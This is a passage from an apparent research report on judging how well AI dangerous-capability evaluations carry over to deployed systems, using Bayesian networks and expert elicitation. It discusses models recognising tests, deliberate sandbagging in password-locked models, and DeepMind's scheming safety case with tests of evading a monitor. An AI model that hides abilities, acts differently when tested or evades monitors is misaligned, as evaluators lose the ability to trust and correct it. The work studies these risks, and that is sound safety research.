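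| Fail | Neither is true, or the documentation is too thin to tell. | The rate is above the limit on every count, or nobody counted the attempts. |

The developer would have to publish the threat model, the tolerable success rate and the task families before testing. All three involve judgement, but reviewers would at least work from the same ones.

Suppose the tolerable rate is 10%. The challenge tasks get a partial grade for relevance because their flaws are meant to be found. They also get a partial grade for precision because their limit is 7% if each task counts separately but 31% if each family of tasks counts once. The simulated network passes on relevance if its security matches the threat model, but it fails on precision with a limit of 26%. Another 19 failed runs would raise its precision grade to partial, and a pass would require 29 different networks. Red teaming fails on precision,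 and its relevance depends on what the specialists wrote down. The most realistic test is therefore one of the least precise, and more runs of the challenge tasks would not make up for its imprecision.

Nobody has tested these definitions. To test them, pairs of reviewers could grade the same evaluations separately and publish their level of agreement before discussing their differences. If agreement is no higher than the 0.524 that Bean and colleagues found, the wording needs more work.

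Precision may not need a grade, because a Bayesian network can use the test's detection rates directly. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs on the simulated network (0.9¹⁰), so ten runs would detect the capability 65% of the time. With 29 runs, the detection rate rises to 95%. Lin and Dinh's table instead gives relevant, well-scaled data a 0.6 probability of being applicable whenever the uncertainty is unacceptable, whether the developer did one run or ten. No similar calculation can replace the relevance grade, because the number of runs does not affect whether the replica resembles the networks that attackers would target.

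## Carrying a test result over to the deployed system

In the cyber example, the developer tested one version of its model, with one set of tools, on a replica of a company's network. It wants to draw a conclusion about the product it will release, which many people will use for months in ways it can't foresee. For reactors, Lin and Dinh grade the equivalent step under "scaling". The AI counterpart is transfer, which is whether a test result holds for the deployed system.

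### Looking for an AI Reynolds number

A laboratory pipe can stand in for a reactor pipe because the same physical laws govern both, and engineers can check the match by calculating the reactor's Reynolds number without causing an accident.

A number that did this job for AI would have to meet some demanding conditions:

- Evaluators can calculate it for the deployed system before anyone misuses that system.
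- Two systems with the same value have the same dangerous abilities.
- The value changes whenever someone alters the system in a way that affects those abilities.

One candidate is the trend in capability over time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. The best scores had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025, but in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A developer who had relied on the trend instead of testing the model could have underestimated its capability by about seven months of progress.

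Even an accurate trend would predict only further benchmark scores. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that these benchmarks differ in their tasks, in the software around the model and in what counts as success. It treats them as separate kinds of evidence, none of which estimates the probability of a real incident.

Another candidate is the length of the tasks a model can complete, usually measured by how long a skilled person would need. Lyptus Research has studied these "time horizons" for cybersecurity, and Epoch AI uses some of its results. The measure is attractive because someone can estimate how long a real attack would take without launching one.

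One of AISI's attack simulations shows where this fails. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, according to *Mythos*, a commentary by the security company Truesec. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the model would succeed at about 96.3% of them (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), and it would complete a 64-step attack about 9% of the time. But AISI's network had no active defenders, and adding them would change the task in ways other than its length. AISI therefore did not conclude that the model could attack well-defended systems.

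Neither candidate meets the second condition, let alone the third. An evaluator can still use trends and task lengths to choose what to test next, but not to show that a test covers the deployed system.

### What imperfect transfer costs

Without such a number, someone has to estimate how likely a result is to transfer. Let *t* be the probability that the tested version has the capability, given that the deployed system has it. If the test raises no false alarms, then:

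detection rate for the deployed system = *t* × detection rate for the tested version

This example reuses the earlier model, which has a 30% chance of being capable, and the earlier test, which detects 90% of capable models. The values of *t* below are invented.

| Value of *t* | Detection rate for the deployed system | Chance that the system is capable after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 4.1% |
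| 90% | 81% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 54% | 16.5% |
| 30% | 27% | 23.8% |

The detection rate can never exceed *t*, so a better test of the same version soon stops helping. If *t* is 60%, even a perfect test would lower the last figure only from 16.5% to 14.6%. Lin and Dinh assign 0.2 to data that fail only on scaling, whether the experiment fell slightly or far short of reactor conditions.

### Weak elicitation and better tools

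Testers may get worse performance from a model than its users will. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim made without reporting how the testers elicited the model's performance is really a claim about a test configuration. Models that fail without tools often succeed with a better set-up.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records. Each agent saw the records up to a certain point and chose the next experiment. The researchers scored each choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the lab decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. But one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge, so a user who knew enough to supply the hint would get more from the same model than its score suggests.

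Users can also get less out of a model than its testers did. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners access to several language models for computer-based biology problems. The models often scored higher alone than the beginners did with the models' help. Weak elicitation in a test is dangerous mainly when the eventual attacker is better at using the model than the testers were.

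A test result also depends on how much computing the test allows. When Epoch AI compiled AISI's results on simulated networks, it used runs of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It made an exception for the older GPT-4o, whose performance had levelled off well before its limit of 10 million. A limit that was high enough for an old model may stop a new one too early, and an attacker can set a higher limit than the tester did.

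Tools often improve after release as well. Writing for METR (2026), a researcher who co-authored a laboratory trial warns that outside developers may take months to build software that makes a model more useful. A test run before release can't include that software. The model's developer could repeat the test when better tools appear, or add a margin for improvement, but it would have to estimate that margin.

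### Further training and quiet updates

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change what a model does in tests. Training in general can have a large effect, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The rate at which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. Testers who had seen only an early version would have badly underestimated how often the finished model made such remarks. This is a reason for caution about the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, because the expert testers mostly used an earlier snapshot.

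A deployed system can also change while its name stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of models from ten developers, using 542 biology prompts that range from harmless to catastrophic. Most models were stable between 6 October and 5 November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This is a change in refusals, not in capability, but it would matter to a developer whose safety case relied on the refusal rate at launch.

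An AI developer could apply the nuclear rule about frozen versions by recording the exact model, safeguards and tools used in each test, and repeating at least part of the evaluation when any of them changes. This would work for the developer's own product, but not for a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, because anyone can fine-tune a copy without telling the developer.

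### Many users, many attempts

According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, another of AISI's simulated attacks, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who ran the test once would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail, while attackers who made ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

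Benchmarks differ in how many attempts they give a model to succeed. Most of those in Epoch AI's index report the average success rate on a single attempt, but Anthropic's test on financial contracts allows eight attempts and OpenAI's simulated networks allow 16. A model that succeeds on 5% of single attempts would succeed at least once in 16 independent attempts 56% of the time, so it could look harmless on a single-attempt benchmark and dangerous on one that allows 16. As with the size of a test, the right number of attempts depends on how many the likely attackers could make in total.

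### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell a test from real use. To measure this, Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked 12 models whether each one came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

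Questions that worked well for one model could do little better than guessing for another, so the researchers chose up to five for each model from a list of 20. Using the same questions for every model understated recognition by as much as 0.08. All the models also tended to find Claude's real transcripts more natural than those from GPT or Gemini, and which model produced a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

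A model's internal activity may also reflect the difference between testing and deployment when its output doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that reads this activity. It separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models studied.

Recognising a test undermines the result only if the model then behaves differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as before, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. This evidence doesn't justify discarding every test that a model recognises. However, the paper also notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model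 appeared to recognise the evaluation.

A practical check for a dangerous-capability evaluation would be to run matched versions of a task, some with obvious signs of a test and some without. A similar success rate on both would be mildly reassuring, unless the model recognised both as tests.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is "sandbagging" when it deliberately performs worse than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied this with two teams. The red team trained some models to underperform unless they received a password, and the blue team tried to identify them. The password let the researchers confirm that an ability was hidden rather than lost.

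A sandbagging model qualified only if it scored at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one task. The gain had to be repeatable and statistically significant over 100 samples. An ordinary test would therefore understate at least one of each such model's abilities by ten points or more. The red team could also include models that were not sandbagging, so the blue team was penalised for being too suspicious.

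This study is also relevant to fine-tuning, because training was enough to create the gap between the two scores. It does not show how often a model would sandbag without such training, and the researchers call their models an imperfect proxy for strategic underperformance. For now, a developer cannot look up a rate of sandbagging, so it has to argue against the possibility that its model is doing so.

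### The nearest thing to a full-scale test

Nobody can ethically test whether an AI model helps a novice make a biological weapon. The closest substitute is a trial with harmless tasks that need similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety filters were off, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

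The main measure was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Those with AI did better on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they got further at almost every intermediate step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI lowers the success rate.

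This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Suppose an evaluator had thought a doubling 30% likely and no effect 70% likely. If a trial of a model with no effect gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a non-significant result is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, so the probability of a doubling falls only from 30% to 22%. If the evaluator had instead thought a tripling 30% likely, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, that probability would fall to 11%.

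#### Why the novices failed

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can't learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the chat transcripts and notebooks and found that bad advice also contributed. In the DNA task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, an apparent success rate of 21% at the hands-on stage.

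But many had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants, so the trial's result may not carry over even to the same novices using current models.

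The test differed from a real attempt in ways that could make success either more or less likely. The researchers made the work easier by supplying an equipped laboratory and splitting the work into separate tasks. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and a more determined user might have. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some university training in biology may also benefit more than novices do, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

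#### Different tasks, different multipliers

AI had a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), in its comparison of earlier studies, lists a 2.53-fold improvement in Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4.

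The outcomes differ too much to compare these multipliers directly, but nobody could have predicted the laboratory result from the computer-based one. Experts and skilled forecasters who tried to predict the laboratory trial expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. A dimensionless number for AI, if one existed, would have been useful for carrying the computer-based result over to the laboratory.

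A trial result also doesn't translate directly into real-world risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a much larger effect, with AI multiplying success by five. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it makes the last step from trial to harm explicit.

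#### Fitting trials into a release schedule

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmarks that developers apply to each new model. This approach makes sense only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out models whose weights are already public.

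Smaller trials fit more easily. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The comparison with Kimi K3 suits the decision because the developer wanted to know how much risk the release would add. But the trial was too small for statistical significance, covered a single virus, tested only planning and used a pre-launch version of Beam. The developer treated the results as just one input to its assessment.

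### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro rests on the claim that the model lacks the stealth or the awareness of its own situation it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report, likewise states that its tests provide evidence that the risk of severe harm is low because the models have limited situational awareness. It adds that outside researchers found the model not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm in the runs where it did scheme.

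*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, dated April 2026, is the work of six reviewers who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Apart from questioning the theory behind the case, they weighed its test results on three dimensions:

- **Proxy validity:** Do the tests represent the ability in question?
- **Performance:** Do the results show convincingly that the model did badly on them?
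- **Transfer:** Do the results support the claim that the deployed system lacks the ability?

For each, they asked the question that a likelihood ratio answers, but they gave their answers in words.

| | Stealth tests | Situational awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Performance | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| Transfer | Weak support | Weak support |

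The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests very informative. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get past a monitoring system. Failures on the other three had more possible explanations. For instance, a model might fail a long strategic task because it plans badly, even if it is good at concealment.

In nine of the eleven situational awareness tests, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it gave up easily or used its tools poorly. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately support the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably show these particular behaviours, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the awareness that would matter in deployment.

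The grades for transfer were weak because the tests differed from the deployment. The stealth tests mainly examined the model by itself, while a deployed agent also has tools, permissions and other software. Most of the awareness tests lasted one session, so they would miss knowledge that builds up in memory over many sessions. The deployed system's instructions might also contain the relevant information.

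DeepMind had anticipated some of this. The defeaters it listed included tests that might be too hard or too specific, future improvements to the software around the model, sandbagging, and the model recognising that it is being tested. It maintained that the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not estimated these remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable, and that it had done nothing to rule out sandbagging.

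#### Why the reviewers gave no likelihood ratios

The reviewers considered publishing likelihood ratios but decided against it. They thought the required probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They also thought the real disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results transferred, so combining the evidence more precisely would not settle them. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful for examining it but did not find the outputs directly useful.

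These objections apply to any Bayesian network for AI evaluations. Subjectivity is not a decisive reason to avoid numbers, because "weak support" is subjective too, and a range can express doubt. If "weak" meant a likelihood ratio between 0.5 and 0.9, a 30% suspicion that the model had the capability would fall to between 18% and 28%. A decision maker could see from that range that these tests should change few minds. The objection about transfer is harder to answer, because a network can include a value for *t*, but the reviewers had no data from which to estimate it.

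They had little contact with DeepMind before reaching their verdict and saw only what it had published. To guard against the developer's bias, they set out to show that the system was unsafe. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make its deployment decision or had written it as research. Their weak grades therefore apply to the published argument, and DeepMind may have had better evidence.

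### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

A good test result may also fail to carry over to the deployed system. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to the model only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software.

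Sceptics doubted that these results showed what the model could do in ordinary conditions. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one who said it was unclear under what conditions the model had found the flaws and what part humans had played. Others noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

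AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* supported part of Anthropic's claim. AISI found the model more capable than earlier ones, with a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. But its simulation had no defenders, so the evaluation didn't establish how the model would perform against a defended network.

Two months later, Epoch AI traced some of the disagreement to a mix-up over versions. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was indeed close to GPT-5.5, while the organisations Anthropic selected received a much stronger one. The models also scored nearly the maximum on several benchmarks, so those benchmarks couldn't show how far apart the two were. On newer, harder benchmarks, the stronger version was clearly better at exploiting known flaws.

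The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so extra searching may explain part of the increase. Extra searching was less likely to inflate the result for curl, a heavily examined piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very capable at finding flaws but that its advantage over earlier models on a fixed budget was uncertain.

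Reports also differ on how much skill the user needs. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that the model finds more with a weaker prompt than its predecessors did, which makes it easier for beginners to use. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) draws on early users' experience and emphasises how much still depends on people who can direct the model and check its findings. Both could be true, since using the model may take less skill than before but still a good deal.

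More runs of the same tests would not have settled these questions. Testing the released version settled the comparison with GPT-5.5. Comparing models on the same budget would help separate a model's ability from the money spent on searching, and adding defenders to the simulated network would address AISI's main reservation. Each change makes the test more like the deployment, so the evaluator has to assume less about whether the result carries over.

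## Filling the probability tables from expert judgement

Nobody has measured how often a test result carries over to a deployed system, so an expert has to estimate that probability, along with most of the others that a network for AI evaluations would need. These probabilities usually affect the network's answer more than its diagram does.

### One number in a published table

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses a small network to assess whether software that passes its tests is correct. The specification affects both the software and the "oracle" used to check whether each test result is right. The software and the oracle together determine whether the tests pass.

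They report that incorrect software would pass 33.07% of the time. But in their table, incorrect software passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% with a bad one, so the overall rate can't exceed 30%. The printed tables give about 14%. Replacing the 30% with 85.7% exactly reproduces both the published figure and a later result of 13.33% for a stricter procedure. Perhaps someone entered 30 and 5 for pass and fail instead of 30 and 70, and the program rescaled them to add up to 100%.

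Correct software almost always passes, so this number largely determines how strongly a pass supports the claim that the software is correct. The likelihood ratio in favour of correct software is about 3 with the number Bloomfield and Rushby seem to have used and about 7 with the one they printed, although the diagram is the same in both cases. They say that they "plucked" their numbers "from the air" and care more about the relationships among them, but anyone relying on such a network for a decision would need the right numbers.

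### Too many rows to fill

Suppose an evaluation's adequacy depends on five yes/no questions: whether the tasks are relevant, there are enough attempts, the elicitation is strong, the grading is reliable and the result transfers. The table needs a probability for every combination of answers, which makes 2⁵ = 32. With three possible answers per question, it needs 3⁵ = 243. An expert who spent three minutes on each of the 243 would need about 12 hours, and many of the combinations would be ones that nobody has ever seen.

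Network builders therefore use shortcuts. A "noisy-OR" treats each parent as a separate possible cause. If several causes are present, the probability of the effect is:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁ is the probability that the first cause would produce the effect by itself, and so on. Suppose weak elicitation alone would make a test miss a capability 40% of the time, and unrealistic tasks alone 30% of the time. With both problems, the test would miss it 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. The builder has to estimate five numbers instead of 32, or six if they add one for misses with no listed cause.

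The shortcut assumes that the causes act independently. This can be false if, for example, a tight limit on computing hardly matters for easy tasks but makes success on long ones very unlikely. A "noisy-AND" makes a similar assumption about requirements. Under that assumption, data that fail on both scaling and uncertainty would have a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 probability of being applicable. Lin and Dinh chose 0.05, so they evidently thought the two faults together were worse than independence implies.

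"Ranked nodes" suit questions with answers such as low, medium and high. The builder places the levels on a scale from 0 to 1, centres the child's distribution on a weighted average of its parents, and chooses its spread. A child with five parents then needs only five weights and a spread.

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A test of the wrong system could score 0 for relevance and 1 on four other criteria, and with equal weights it would average 0.8. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, find this weakness in a published method that averages grades on a five-point scale. Someone using that method might accept a safety claim even though the evidence came from a different system. Builders can instead use a weighted minimum, which gives the worst grade the most influence,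 but someone has to judge which rule fits.

### Getting probabilities from experts

Experts tend to give better estimates when they follow a set procedure than when someone casually asks them for numbers. A common one is IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first makes private estimates, so that a confident colleague can't sway them. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them, which often reveals that two people understood a question differently. Finally, they revise their estimates in private and the organisers combine them.

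For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. Asking for the confidence separately is meant to reduce experts' common tendency to give overly narrow ranges.

Experts' estimates can also be combined with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an estimate as if it came from a number of past observations, with more observations for a more confident expert. For example, an estimated success rate of 10% that counts as 20 observations represents two successes in 20 attempts. If ten real attempts then all failed, the estimate would fall to two in 30, or 6.7%.

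#### Weighting experts by their record

The simplest way to combine experts' judgements is to weight them equally. Roger Cooke's "classical model" instead gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices as seed questions before asking experts to predict future ones.

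Cooke's method gives each expert two scores, calibration and information. Calibration measures how closely the expert's stated confidence matches how often their ranges contain the true answer. For example, ranges given with 90% confidence should contain it about 90% of the time. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert can be well calibrated while giving ranges too wide to be useful. Each expert's weight is based on the product of the two scores.

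Cooke and Goossens compared these weights with equal weights in 45 studies, and Cooke's weights scored higher in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results, and judged the results by the method's own formula. Testing the weights on the questions used to set them gives them an advantage over equal weights.

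A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and check them on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. The advantage is real but smaller than the original comparison suggested, and it was still measured on seed questions rather than the questions the experts were hired to answer.

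The number of seed questions also matters, because a poorly calibrated expert can look well calibrated on a small set by chance. If an expert's "90%" ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, there is still a 15% chance that they will contain it on at least nine of ten seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

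Researchers can easily study the effect of more seed questions by using language models as the experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of models answering exam-style questions. With five seed questions per subject, the panel was 85.85% accurate, slightly worse than the 86.52% from a simpler "global" weighting. With fifty, Cooke's weights did better, at 87.42% against 86.78%.

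#### Few known answers for AI evaluations

Good seed questions resemble the real ones. For an AI evaluation, a real question might be how likely a test is to miss a capability the model has. To score answers to similar seed questions, the organisers would need negative test results where someone later established whether the model had the capability, and few exist.

Forecasts of trial results are one substitute. Experts and skilled forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial. That is a reason to be cautious about experts' forecasts in this field, but it is only one trial, and large trials are slow and expensive.

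Researchers could also create test cases with known answers by training models to hide abilities behind a password, as in the sandbagging study. Experts could predict which tests would expose each hidden ability, and the organisers could score their predictions. This would be easy enough to repeat many times, though an expert who predicts well for these models might do worse with one that nobody trained to hide anything.

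### SaferAI's cyberattack networks

In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published the most detailed Bayesian networks for AI risk so far. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine of them, each for a different kind of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

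Each network starts with benchmark results, represented by the hardest task that an AI model can complete. The benchmarks are Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. The results affect four factors, which the network multiplies to estimate the yearly loss:

loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack has to get through every step, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each step. Experts estimate each of these on the assumption that the attacker completed the step before. If either of two independent techniques would be enough for a step, the network calculates that step's chance as P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). This keeps the tables small, but the network can't calculate, for instance, how likely one step is to succeed given that another did.

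#### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. They worked on only one network, about ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert estimated the network's ten factors at five levels of AI capability, gave a range and an explanation for each of the 50 estimates, and revised them after a discussion. To save some effort, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

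Linking each factor to one benchmark also kept the work manageable. With two benchmarks of five levels each, every factor would need 25 estimates instead of five, and each expert would have to provide 250.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This may partly be because quantities, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1.

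Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Another gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering that baseline. These experts had strong track records in cybersecurity, which doesn't necessarily make someone good at estimating probabilities.

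#### Main results

In seven of the nine networks, attackers using the best AI of October 2025 caused a higher expected loss than attackers without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. Expected losses were even higher with a hypothetical model that could complete all the benchmark tasks. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the networks.

The expected loss fell in the other two networks, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates for eight of the nine networks, including these two. Its explanation for the fall was that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also noticed that its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

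Narrower ranges can lower the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the networks calculate it as:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose an estimator's best guess for the baseline damage is $10 million, with a range from $1 million to $100 million, which gives an average of $23.5 million. If the estimator keeps the same best guess for attacks with AI but narrows the range to between $5 million and $15 million, the average falls to $10 million. The network's output would show AI cutting the average damage by more than half, although the estimator expected no change in the most likely outcome.

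Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. The AI models they treated as state of the art are also more than a year old.

#### The language model and the human experts

Murray and colleagues also compared Claude's estimates for the ransomware network with those of the nine experts. The prompts given to Claude described five imaginary specialists with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower.

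Errors like that multiply. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, the calculated loss would be 0.3³ = 2.7% of what it should be. The actual gap was smaller, but the experts' estimate of the increase in risk was still more than ten times Claude's in some cases.

The experts Claude simulated also agreed with one another more than the real ones did, and a second round of estimates didn't improve the results. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from a model that could do a harder task, even though, according to the prompt, it could do all the easier ones too. Nobody knows the true values, so none of this proves that the human experts were closer to them.

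### Berkeley's phishing network

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, sketch a network for phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to steal information or gain access. Some nodes represent the attack, such as how well the AI writes, and others represent the defences, such as email filters. The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

The network is an illustration, and most of the work of filling in its tables remains. Some of the necessary data exist. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of people clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and written, about the same as for messages by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. But clicking in an experiment isn't the same as opening an email at work, so someone would have to adjust the figure. Jackson and colleagues found no standard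 method for turning evaluation results into probabilities.

They also acknowledge that nobody has a record of past outcomes to validate such a network against. They suggest weaker checks, such as whether the network covers all the important variables, agrees with red-teaming results and would have predicted recent attacks.

The Berkeley and SaferAI networks both estimate risk, not the adequacy of an evaluation. SaferAI's network treats a benchmark score as a fact and estimates how much damage a model with that score might help to cause. If weak elicitation made the score too low, the damage estimate would also be too low, and nothing in the network would indicate a problem.

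An adequacy network's output could feed into SaferAI's risk network, because the risk network can accept a range of possible capabilities instead of a single score. Suppose a model completes the second-hardest task in a test but not the hardest, and the adequacy network gives a 20% probability that the model could complete the hardest with better tools. The risk network could then give 80% weight to the capability level of the second-hardest task and 20% to that of the hardest.

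### A panel of fifty language models

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, replaced all human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies made forecasts, received a summary of all the forecasts and forecast again. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the forecasts fell below ten percentage points.

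To validate the panel, Barrett and colleagues gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions appeared after the model's training data ended, but their answers were known by the time of the trial. On this set, the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, even though some forecasters had seen months of later news.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 40% of the questions resolved as yes, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those from Metaculus. Its members also tended to disagree more when the panel was wrong, which would be a useful warning sign, but the pattern narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

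Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters, which are specific reasons a safety case might fail. The safety case here argued that a model couldn't help with cyberattacks. The panel gave seven of the defeaters probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 68% for the possibility that combined test scores miss real capabilities. It gave 19% to the remaining one, that the model schemes and resists fine-tuning.

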